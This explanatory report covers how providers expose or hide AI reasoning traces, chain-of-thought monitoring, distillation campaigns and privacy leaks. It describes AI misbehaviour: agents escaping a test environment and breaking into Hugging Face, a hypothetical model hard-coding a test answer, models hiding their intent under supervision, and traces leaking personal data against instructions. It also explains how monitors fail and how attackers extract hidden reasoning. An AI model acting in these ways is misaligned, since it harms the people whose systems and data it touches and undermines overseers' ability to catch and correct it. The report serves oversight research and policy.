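# Choosing when an AI model's reasoning is shown, summarised or hidden

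## What can be shown of a model's reasoning, and to whom?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, two of the leading models of late 2026, both do this. The working is ordinary text, often much longer than the answer. The provider and the deployer share the decision about who may read it. The provider is the company that trains the model or serves it through an interface, and the deployer is the organisation that builds a product or process on the model. The end user, who talks to the product or is affected by its decisions, mostly sees what those two pass on.

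The decision is awkward because people want to use the same text for very different purposes. A safety team can search it for signs that the model is about to do something it shouldn't, while a rival company can train its own model on it, which is called distillation. If an AI system turns someone down for a loan, they may want to read the text as an explanation, though it may not accurately explain the decision.

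### From a request to a trace and an answer

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's guide for developers, uses a small request as its example: find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, that is, the largest whole number that divides both. A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it runs a computation over all the text so far, picks a next token, appends it and starts again. A model with no room for working has to land on the answer almost at once. A reasoning model can go through Euclid's method on the page:

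- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21, the last remainder before zero. Each line the model writes becomes input to the lines after it, so 147 is already in the text when the model uses it in the second division.

The full, unedited text of this working is the reasoning trace, which researchers also call the raw chain of thought. Even for this request, a real trace would probably be messier than three clean lines. It might start with an unfinished list of the factors of 462, then switch to Euclid's algorithm, and end with a check that 21 × 51 = 1071 and 21 × 22 = 462.

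Technically, the trace differs very little from the answer. *what is reasoning*, a developer's essay, criticises the industry for making traces sound exotic when they "really are just text". The mechanism is easy to see in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have open weights (parameters that anyone may download and run). The model writes a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, followed by its working, and then a marker that opens a "final" channel, followed by the answer. A parser, which is ordinary software outside the model, splits the text at the markers and sends the pieces to different places. Showing or hiding the reasoning therefore happens after the model has written it. A developer who asks Anthropic for no readable reasoning still pays for all the reasoning tokens.

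### The forms in which the working can arrive

Showing the full reasoning trace is the most open option. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine gets the full trace automatically. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI returns it from the models they host.

A reasoning summary is a shorter account of the trace, usually written by a second model. In Anthropic's system, the reasoning model never receives the summary. For the divisor request, the summary in the guide consists of a note to use the Euclidean algorithm, plus the three divisions and the result. Readers can easily mistake a summary for the trace itself because it is often written in the first person. Another version of the same summary, for example, begins "I need to find the GCD".

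Readers can't easily tell from a summary what it has left out. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that summarising can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can make a trace seem more coherent than it was. In the untidy trace imagined above, a summary would probably drop the abandoned list of factors first. OpenAI does report how many reasoning tokens each request used, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, so readers get a hint of how much was cut.

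A provider can also withhold all of the reasoning text. Anthropic's setting for this returns a reasoning block with an empty text field, followed by the answer. The answer starts to arrive sooner because the server doesn't stream any reasoning first.

An encrypted reasoning block is a copy of the trace that the provider returns in unreadable form, so that the deployer's software can send it back with the next request. This is useful when the deployer has arranged for the provider to store nothing. Suppose the person now asks for the least common multiple of the same two numbers, and the earlier working would help. The deployer's software sends back the block, which it can't read, and the provider's server decrypts it and puts the working back into the model's input. Anthropic attaches such a block to both summaries and empty fields, so an encrypted block usually accompanies some other form.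 Anthropic may also return a block with no readable text where it has redacted part of the reasoning for safety.

The explanation inside an answer is separate from all of this, though people sometimes confuse them. Anthropic's sample answer to the divisor request also introduces the Euclidean algorithm and describes dividing repeatedly and taking remainders, but the model wrote that passage for the reader, as part of the answer. Li and colleagues rank four kinds of access by their distance from the model's computation, and place user-facing explanations furthest away, beyond summaries.

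The internal computation itself comes first in their ranking, and no display setting can show it. Latent reasoning is computation inside the model that never becomes text. Between one token and the next, a model works on long lists of numbers called hidden states. An ordinary reasoning model uses its hidden state to pick a token, then feeds that token's numerical code back in as the next input. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes how a model built for latent reasoning instead takes the hidden state itself as its next input, repeats this for a number of steps, and returns to text only to generate the answer. For the divisor request, the remainders would exist only as patterns of numbers, and the first readable output would be 21.

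Conventional models also do some reasoning without writing it down. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) collects evidence that, before the relevant text appears, hidden states already carry information about whether an answer will be correct. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that stronger base models can do more without writing anything down. A model good enough at arithmetic could give 21 immediately. Even a provider that shows all written reasoning would then have nothing to display, and an investigator would need tools for reading the model's internals.

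### One request, several readers

The end user and the deployer are the obvious readers of a model's reasoning, but others read it to oversee the model. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A monitor is a person or model that checks an AI system's reasoning or actions for misbehaviour. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier AI agent now typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text.

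Outside auditors can do the other two jobs if someone gives them access. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days on site. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that their evidence was a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning.

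Another AI agent can also be a reader, when one model's output becomes the next model's input. Attackers can get access meant for other readers by signing up as customers or breaking into the logs.

Suppose a company builds a maths tutor on a hosted model. It asks the provider for summaries, keeps them in its own logs, and shows students only the answers. The provider runs a monitor over the full traces. A single request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 then reaches its possible readers like this:

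| Reader | Form of the working | What the reader has |
|---|---|---|
| Student (end user) | Nothing readable | The answer, 21, with any explanation the answer includes |
| Tutoring company (deployer) | Summary and encrypted block | The three divisions, plus a string it cannot read |
| Provider's monitor | Full trace | Everything, including the abandoned list of factors |
| Outside auditor | Full trace, if the provider agrees | The same as the monitor, or else only the company's logs |
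| Another agent, which picks the next exercise | Nothing readable | The number 21 |
| Attacker | Depends on whose place they take | The answer if posing as a student, the summary if they get into the company's logs |

What each party sees is decided separately. The monitor can see reasoning that is hidden from the student, and the company could start showing students its summaries without changing what the monitor receives. The provider limits what the deployer can get, and the deployer decides how much of that to pass on.

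If the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would have the full trace, but no monitor unless it built one to replace the provider's. It would still have to decide what to show the student. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises those who run the model not to show the raw trace to end users, because it might contain harmful content or reveal the deployer's instructions to the model.

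### What a trace leaves out and what it gives away

A reader with the full trace still has to judge how informative it is, and can easily confuse two properties in doing so.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace shows what determined the answer. Suppose the prompt for the divisor problem included an answer key with 21 in it, and the model took its answer from the key. If its trace contains three correct divisions and no mention of the key, the trace is unfaithful even though the arithmetic is right. A trace full of bad arithmetic, on the other hand, might accurately record how the model got its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that in its experiments on grade-school maths, right answers often came with invalid traces, and more often on harder problems.

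Whether a trace counts as faithful depends on how faithfulness is defined. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) offers a strict standard and a relaxed one. In its examples, a model has seen a clue reading "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In one invented trace, the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and later raises the question of what 16 plus 7 is. This trace fails the strict standard because it never acknowledges the clue, but passes the relaxed one because it shows every major step from the clue to 23. A trace that attributes 23 to divine inspiration and shows no steps fails both.

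Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict misbehaviour from what it can read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts actions, outputs and any other available evidence, so a monitor need not rely on a reasoning trace. Monitorability also depends on the monitor, because a more capable one will catch misbehaviour that a weaker one misses. Li and colleagues therefore define it relative to a class of monitors, which must do better than a simple baseline on cases held back for testing.

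A trace can be a badly incomplete account of what caused a model's behaviour and still let a monitor catch a problem. In a variant of the running request, a company asks an agent to write a function that computes greatest common divisors, and the only test uses 1071 and 462. The model writes in its trace that, since the test covers just this pair, the function can return 21. The trace may not include why the model took the shortcut. Perhaps its training rewarded passing tests, or perhaps a line in the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) stressed speed. Even without that explanation, a monitor that reads the trace can stop the code before anyone relies on it. A monitor that sees only a summary saying the model wrote the function and passed the test would miss the shortcut.

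METR's results are consistent with this. Its automatic detector recognised the use of a planted clue in 99.3% of cases, and did nearly as well on clues so easy that models often left them unmentioned. A monitor can also judge badly even when it has the information it needs. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three models some security analyses, with traces and reference answers, and the jury's exact verdicts were less accurate than always guessing the most common label. We can infer little from this failure about whether the traces were faithful.

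Unfaithfulness alone is a weak reason to withhold traces from monitors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere, takes a similar position. It acknowledges that reading traces misses some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, but still recommends investing in it.

### What the choice turns on

Three considerations matter most when deciding whether to show a reader the full reasoning, a summary or nothing. One is attacker access, meaning what a hostile reader could do with the text. Distillation is the best-known danger, but a trace can also expose the system prompt, or harmful detail that the model considered but left out of its answer.

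Monitoring needs depend on who has to catch misbehaviour, how quickly, and from which form of the reasoning. A monitor that must block an action needs the reasoning immediately. Someone must also store it if an investigator might need it a month later.

The third is user recourse, a person's means of questioning, correcting or seeking a remedy for an AI system's answer or decision. Showing the full trace doesn't always help, because a trace can mislead the person who relies on it. Even specialists take traces for explanations. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning and estimated that almost a quarter of them, and 38% of the medical papers, treated it as a way to make models interpretable. Recourse can also depend on text that the user never sees. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI which nobody can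 monitor undermines accountability. An investigator who can read the trace may help a person with a complaint more than a copy of it would.

The balance between these considerations depends on the setting. Almost anyone can sign up for a consumer chat product, so attackers can see whatever form of the reasoning ordinary users see. An enterprise agent acts inside a company's systems, and the company will want to know why the agent deleted a file or paid an invoice. An organisation that hosts an open-weight model itself has access to every trace and must do any monitoring itself. In a multi-agent pipeline, another model may read the reasoning and act on it before any person has seen it.

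## What do the main providers show, and why?

OpenAI has withheld the full trace of its hosted reasoning models since it released the first, an early version of o1, in September 2024. Anthropic and Google showed more at first, then switched to summaries in 2025. According to their developer guides at the end of 2026, these three companies and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offer a summary at most. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, still returns the trace itself.

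### How the trace went out of view

OpenAI gave its reasons for hiding o1's raw reasoning trace in the post that launched the model, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace, and it spent most of the passage on monitoring. For example, a company could search a hidden trace for signs that the model was manipulating its user. This would work only if the trace was faithful and legible, and if OpenAI didn't train the model to make it presentable. OpenAI admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. It also showed users a summary written by a model. The post does include several raw traces, which OpenAI chose as examples of how o1-preview solved hard problems.

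Anthropic made the opposite choice five months later. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it showed the raw trace to developers and to paying users of its Claude chat app. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives its arguments for and against this. Anthropic expected users to find answers easier to understand and check if they could see the reasoning. Its alignment researchers had already used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its replies to spot possible deception. Anthropic also found the traces fun to watch, and some of its researchers with backgrounds in maths and physics thought the model worked through hard problems much as they did.

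Anthropic's list of drawbacks was longer. The trace sounded more detached than Claude's usual replies, because Anthropic hadn't applied its character training to it, and it contained wrong turns and half-formed ideas. Anthropic's research also suggested that models very often leave factors that affect their decisions out of their reasoning. Attackers might study the trace to build better jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic also raised a concern it called much more speculative, that a model might start to hide some of its reasoning if it learned in training that people would see it.

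Only the last two of these are strong arguments for withholding the trace. Having a second model summarise an unfaithful trace doesn't make it more faithful, and readers who dislike the tone can skip to the answer.

Even with Claude 3.7, Anthropic didn't show everything. In the rare cases when the reasoning included potentially harmful material, on subjects such as cyber attacks or dangerous weapons, Anthropic encrypted that part and told the user that the rest was unavailable. It called the visible trace a research preview. For later models, it suggested a compromise in which the model would answer truthfully when asked about its reasoning but wouldn't reveal it by default.

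The next models, released in May 2025, came with summaries. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 4*, a smaller model would condense long traces, but only about 5% of the time, because most traces were short enough to display in full. Developers who needed the raw text for advanced prompt engineering could ask the sales team for a "Developer Mode". In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025), the company said the purpose was "to preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", but didn't specify what the models needed securing against.

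For a while, the reasoning developers received depended on the Claude model they called. In August 2025, Anthropic still returned the full trace from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a summary from Claude 4 models, through the same interface. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sells access to Claude, and its *Differences in thinking across model versions* describes the same split.

Anthropic has since reduced how much reasoning it shows even further. On models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the first few lines of a summary are more detailed than the rest, which helps developers adjust their prompts. Claude Mythos Preview dropped that detailed opening. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return no readable reasoning unless a developer asks for it, whereas Anthropic showed almost all of it less than two years earlier.

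Google made its change in the same week as Claude 4's release. It had already removed raw traces from its Gemini developer interface, but had left them in AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. In *Gemini API I/O updates*, Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) announced that the developer interface would now offer summaries and that AI Studio would switch to them too. Google's more general announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, presented the summaries as a step towards "more transparency" and didn't mention that AI Studio users would lose the raw traces. Those users objected in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, where a Google employee replied with a much fuller explanation.

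### What a developer can get at the end of 2026

The table is based on the companies' developer guides. Google's entry comes from the Korean edition of its guide, *Gemini 생각* ("Gemini thinking"). That edition dates from September 2026 and covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, so it predates Gemini 4.

| Provider and model | What arrives by default | The most a developer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent models | An empty reasoning field and an encrypted block (the "omitted" setting) | A summary ("summarized"), or only short progress notes ("updates", in beta) |
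| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning switched on | A summary and an encrypted block | A summary |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | The answer and a count of reasoning tokens, plus an encrypted block if OpenAI stores nothing | A summary, sometimes only after organisation verification |
| Google, Gemini 3 series | The answer and an encrypted block | A summary |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | An encrypted block | A summary |
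| DeepSeek, V4 in thinking mode | The full trace, in a field next to the answer | The full trace |

Anthropic's guide says that what a developer sees is "never the raw chain of thought", whatever the setting. On several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer can lead to a refusal, which Anthropic labels "reasoning_extraction".

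Providers use the word "summary" for very different texts. OpenAI's sample request asks for the capital of France. The answer is six words long, and the summary runs to more than seventy, mostly about keeping the answer brief. A reader learns little from it, though such a simple question left little to explain. The sample in xAI's *Reasoning* concerns a projectile launched from a cliff at 30 metres per second, and its summary reads almost like a full trace. It sets out the conservation of energy, works through each equation to a speed of about 42.4 metres per second, and explains why the launch angle doesn't matter, in enough detail for a student to check the physics.

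Google gives developers more control over how much the model reasons than over what they can read of its reasoning. Google says the thinking level setting applies to the raw trace and doesn't affect the length of the summary. A simple request may produce no summary if the model didn't reason enough to generate one.

xAI's guide also shows how little the customer's view tells us about the provider's. Grok 4.7 sends an encrypted block with every response through xAI's main developer interface. This default doesn't stop the company, which the guide now calls SpaceXSI, from keeping the trace on its own servers.

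How much reasoning is shown can also depend on which company hosts the model. Google Cloud resells xAI's Grok models, and according to its *Reasoning for Grok Models*, responses include a count of reasoning tokens but no separate field for the reasoning. A company that buys Grok there may see less of the reasoning than one that buys it from xAI.

DeepSeek's approach is much simpler. When thinking mode is on, DeepSeek returns the trace in a field called "reasoning_content", at the same level as the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode*. Tencent, another Chinese company, hosts DeepSeek V4 on its own cloud and does the same, according to Tencent Cloud's *DeepSeek 调用指南* ("DeepSeek calling guide"). Other Chinese providers may not show their traces. According to Tencent's guide, most models in a group that includes OpenAI's models, Claude and the Chinese GLM models don't expose their reasoning,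 unlike DeepSeek. The guide doesn't specify whether GLM does.

### Chat apps

Chat apps are harder to describe reliably than developer interfaces with named settings, because a provider can redesign its app at any time. Company statements from 2024 and 2025 nevertheless suggest that all three providers came to use summaries in their apps. OpenAI launched o1-preview in ChatGPT and chose summaries for the o1 series. Google's consumer app, also called Gemini, was showing summaries by May 2025. Of the three, only Anthropic is known to have shown app users raw traces as a matter of policy, and it began summarising the long ones with Claude 4.

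Most chat products built on these models belong to other companies, which have to request a summary before they can display one. Anthropic recommends the "omitted" setting for any application that doesn't show reasoning to its users. That setting is already the default on its recent models, so a company that never changes it will have no reasoning to show. Summaries are also opt-in at OpenAI and Google. I expect these defaults to decide what many products show.

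### Paying for reasoning that never arrives

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all charge for the reasoning tokens they withhold. In a sample response to a logic puzzle in Google's guide, the model uses 297 tokens for the reasoning and 171 for the answer. Google charges for all 468, so about 63% of the output tokens the customer pays for are hidden. Asking for a summary doesn't change this.

Anthropic bills in the same way, though in August 2025, at least, it didn't charge for writing the summary itself.

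A customer can pay for reasoning and get no answer. Developers often cap the number of tokens a model may generate, and reasoning counts towards the cap. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, OpenAI returns an incomplete response and charges for the tokens used. OpenAI suggests that developers who are starting to experiment reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together. Google also charges for the reasoning when an answer comes back cut off or empty.

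Long conversations can add a second charge for reasoning. If the developer's software sends back the reasoning blocks from earlier turns, most of Anthropic's recent models keep them in the conversation by default, and Anthropic bills them as input. In a ten-turn conversation, a customer could pay for the first turn's reasoning once as output and nine more times as input, though caching makes repeated text cheaper.

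Developers can reduce these costs by asking for less reasoning, but they can't switch it off on the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra reject requests to do so, and xAI doesn't allow it on Grok 4.7. Claude may still skip reasoning on a simple request.

As a result, customers can see how many hidden tokens the model used, but they can't read the text to check whether it used them well or repeated the same reasoning.

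### Which of the reasons are about safety?

The providers give five kinds of reasons. Preventing misuse and keeping the trace fit for monitoring are safety reasons. Preventing copying is mainly a commercial reason. Speed and user experience are product reasons, which I'd also count as commercial.

**Copying.** In 2024 OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among the factors behind its decision without elaborating, presumably because rivals could train their own models on o1's traces. OpenAI is more direct in its current guide, where it describes its limits on reusing encrypted reasoning blocks as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Copying may also be a safety problem, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but OpenAI didn't make that argument in the o1 post.

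DeepSeek, by contrast, allowed copying. In its documentation for an earlier model, it told users they could "view, display, and distill" the trace. Hiding the trace would have done little to prevent copying anyway, because DeepSeek's models have open weights.

Google's case for summaries rests mostly on **user experience**. The staff member who replied in *Massive Regression* wrote that only a very small percentage of people read the raw reasoning in the Gemini app, and that summaries made it a better product. That seems plausible for an app aimed at everyone, but it doesn't explain why developers should lose the raw reasoning, and the staff member accepted that they had good uses for it. He or she could even imagine it becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more within their reasoning and developers need to follow what happened. Google said at the time that it could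 explore bringing raw reasoning back to AI Studio. More than a year later, its guide for the developer interface still listed only summaries.

I think user experience is a weak reason to withhold the trace altogether. It is a good reason to show a summary first, but an app could still put the full text behind a button for the few people who want it.

Anthropic's main argument for the "omitted" setting is that the answer starts sooner, which makes sense for an application that would never display the reasoning. But speed doesn't explain why no setting returns the raw trace. Summarising takes an extra model and adds a little delay, so sending the trace as the model writes it would be faster.

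**Misuse.** In its current guide, Anthropic credits summaries with "preventing misuse" but doesn't specify what kind. It was more specific in February 2025, when it raised concerns about jailbreaks and harmful material in the trace itself. "Misuse" could also include distillation, as could the phrase "securing our models" in the statement to Axios. If so, this apparent safety reason is partly commercial. Similarly, OpenAI requires some organisations to complete verification before they can get summaries. It says this is for safe deployment, but checking who is asking would also help against rivals.

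In 2025, Anthropic made an exception and was willing to give raw traces to customers who went through its sales team. This suggests that it hid the traces because it worried about who might read them, whether jailbreakers or competitors, rather than because they were too slow or too ugly to show anyone.

OpenAI argued in 2024 that a company that shows the trace will want to train it to look acceptable, and that this training makes the trace less useful for monitoring. Some evidence supports the second claim. OpenAI has since reported that models can learn to hide their intent and continue misbehaving when their reasoning is strongly supervised. The first claim is less secure, because Anthropic showed Claude 3.7's raw trace without putting it through character training, and instead warned users that it might sound detached.

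## What can an attacker gain from reasoning that is shown?

An attacker can get four things from a reasoning trace. A rival company can train its own model on the text, which mainly hurts the provider. The trace may contain someone's private data, and a leak hurts both that person and the deployer who was supposed to protect the data. It may repeat the deployer's confidential instructions, which hurts the deployer. It may also contain harmful material that the model left out of its answer, which could hurt people who have never used the product.

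There is far more public information about copying than about the other three, probably because the companies that lose from copying also have the logs.

### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

To distil a model, an attacker usually collects its responses to a set of questions, then trains a weaker student model to predict those responses token by token. Suppose a question asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. If the response is only "21", the student gets feedback on a token or two, and nothing shows how to reach the answer. If the response includes the three divisions that lead to 21, the student gets feedback at every step, and each step is small enough to learn. It can then use the same steps on numbers it has never seen. A messier trace might also teach it when to check a result or give up on an approach.

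*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measures how much a teacher's reasoning helps in training a student model to carry out tasks on websites. A student trained on the teacher's actions and full reasoning succeeded at 41.5% of the tasks in the WebArena benchmark. A student trained without the reasoning succeeded at 33.6%, about four fifths as many. Cutting each block of reasoning off after 500 characters produced a worse student than removing the reasoning altogether, at 31.0%, perhaps because the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

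A copier who can't get the trace can, for example, have another model invent a plausible one that leads from the question to the answer. According to *TraceForge* (2026), earlier work found that student models trained on invented traces could beat those trained on answers alone, and sometimes even those trained on the original traces, though results on coding were weaker.

An attacker can also train a model on answers alone. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI was already hiding o1's reasoning trace, so hiding the trace doesn't stop copying, though it makes copying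 harder and less effective.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Google and Anthropic both described large attempts to copy their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to get Gemini to output its full reasoning instead of the usual summaries. The questions covered a wide variety of tasks, which suggested to Google that the attacker wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google, which didn't name the attacker, says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

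Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that ran large networks of fake accounts. Anthropic's second report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers seven Chinese companies. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the six companies whose exchanges it counted in either report.

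| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
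| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

Only some of the 16 million exchanges in the February total were aimed at Claude's reasoning. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the total and targeted coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1%. In some of its exchanges, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. In others, it had Claude grade answers, or write replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces only in a later phase of its campaign.

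Reasoning was a much bigger target by September. Anthropic says that Alibaba's campaign, the largest it has measured, targeted the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It also says that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu built systems to collect Claude's reasoning, and that some of these systems recovered reasoning Anthropic had hidden. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic told US senators in June about nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba's Qwen lab between April and June. The September figure is more than five times as high for a partly overlapping period, so either the campaign grew very quickly over the summer or Anthropic found many more of the accounts.

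### How far to believe the accusations

Sceptics have questioned Anthropic's motives and the line it draws between legitimate use and exploitation. Erik Cambria, a professor of AI at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNBC that this boundary is "often blurry", according to TechInformed. Distillation is standard practice in the industry, and US companies routinely distil their own models.

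Anthropic's evidence partly supports Cambria. In its example of a suspicious prompt, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Plenty of ordinary customers might write that. Anthropic says the prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Someone copying the model patiently might stay below that level, and a legitimate customer with a very repetitive task might look like a copier. The fake accounts are much less ambiguous. If Anthropic is right, these companies used false identities to get a service it had refused to sell them, and distillation being common doesn't excuse that.

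Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested to Rest of World that Anthropic may have gone public in February partly to build a case against letting Chinese companies buy more chips. In the same post, Anthropic argued that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips and so strengthens the case for export controls. Having a motive doesn't make Anthropic's figures wrong, but it is a good reason to want outside confirmation, and the company published totals and descriptions but not the logs behind them.

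In September, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI provided some confirmation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, and lists the extraction of reasoning among their more advanced tactics. But the advisory carelessly lists Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 a month after R1 came out, so it could only have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

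Chinese critics dismiss the accusations more broadly. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a June report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. Three months after the report, Anthropic accused SenseTime of training on Claude conversations bought from data vendors.

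Others accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy because US companies trained their models on text scraped from the internet, often without permission. Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* replies that people can sue US companies for copyright infringement in US courts, and that the US government has a security interest in keeping copied capabilities out of the Chinese military, whatever the companies did. This is a reasonable argument for government action, but it does little to support the claim that the companies are innocent victims, which the article doesn't try to defend.

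The main uncertainty is how much the copiers gained. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of exchanges reflects a company's effort but doesn't measure how much its model learned, and Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily measure the gain from any one campaign.

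### What governments have done

The US response began on 22 April, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to create a public list of companies responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day, the White House promised in a memo to share more information with AI companies and help them detect extraction. In July, US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

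Existing law gives providers little help. TechInformed cites lawyers who think an AI company probably doesn't hold copyright in what its model writes. A provider would have to rely on its terms of service, which are hard to enforce against a company in another country that signed up under false names.

The September advisory concentrates on technical defences. It recommends, among other things, that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers to make the text less useful for training. Cambria's blurry boundary matters here too, because a legitimate customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and might never find out why.

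*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the US hadn't put any of these companies on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, over distillation. The providers' own defences may have had more effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One anonymous source partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

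### When copying hurts other people

Anthropic's September account includes several distillation attacks that put average users at risk, though Google says such attacks don't typically do so. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as its Kimi model's. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. One customer, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise, sent internal code and working login credentials from several companies, with no way of knowing that they would go to an American company.

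DeepSeek and Xiaomi also fed their users' conversations into Claude, according to Anthropic. Some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. Resellers often access Claude with credentials stolen from legitimate customers, and some save the conversations they relay and sell them to AI companies.

These leaks happened because conversations with a strong model, especially its reasoning, are valuable training material. They didn't come from the text of a trace. Hiding the trace may make such leaks worse if it leads copiers to buy other people's conversations.

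### Private data in the trace

A trace can expose personal data even when the answer doesn't. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI models acting as personal assistants. Its main test uses 20 invented people, each with a profile of 26 details such as name, age and health conditions. In each prompt, the assistant is in one of eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment, and has to decide whether to share one detail, such as the person's age, which a doctor may need but a restaurant doesn't. Combining the people, details and situations gives 4,160 prompts.

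The prompts also told the models to keep private details out of their reasoning and write placeholders instead. The eight reasoning models mostly did not comply. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces included at least one real detail, with six of the eight models between 49% and 55%. Seven models used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 used one in about 5%.

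Traces usually leaked because the model recalled a single detail. Green and colleagues labelled a sample of leaky traces by hand, and about three quarters of the labels were for this kind of recollection. For example, when asked whether to reveal someone's age, a model would often start by writing the age down.

When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers that kept private details private rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning traces that used private details also rose, by about 12 points. Someone who checked only the answers would think longer reasoning had made the models safer.

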